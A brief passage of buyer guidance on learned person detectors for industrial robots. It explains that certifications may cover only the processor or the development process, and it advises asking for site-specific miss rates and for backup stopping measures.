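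Until TS 22440 is final, buyers need to read a certificate for a learned person detector carefully, because it may cover only the processor or the company's software development process. Neither determines how often the network misses a crouching worker. Buyers also need the measured miss rate for the postures, clothing and lighting at their site, and need to know what else will stop the robot when the network misses someone.
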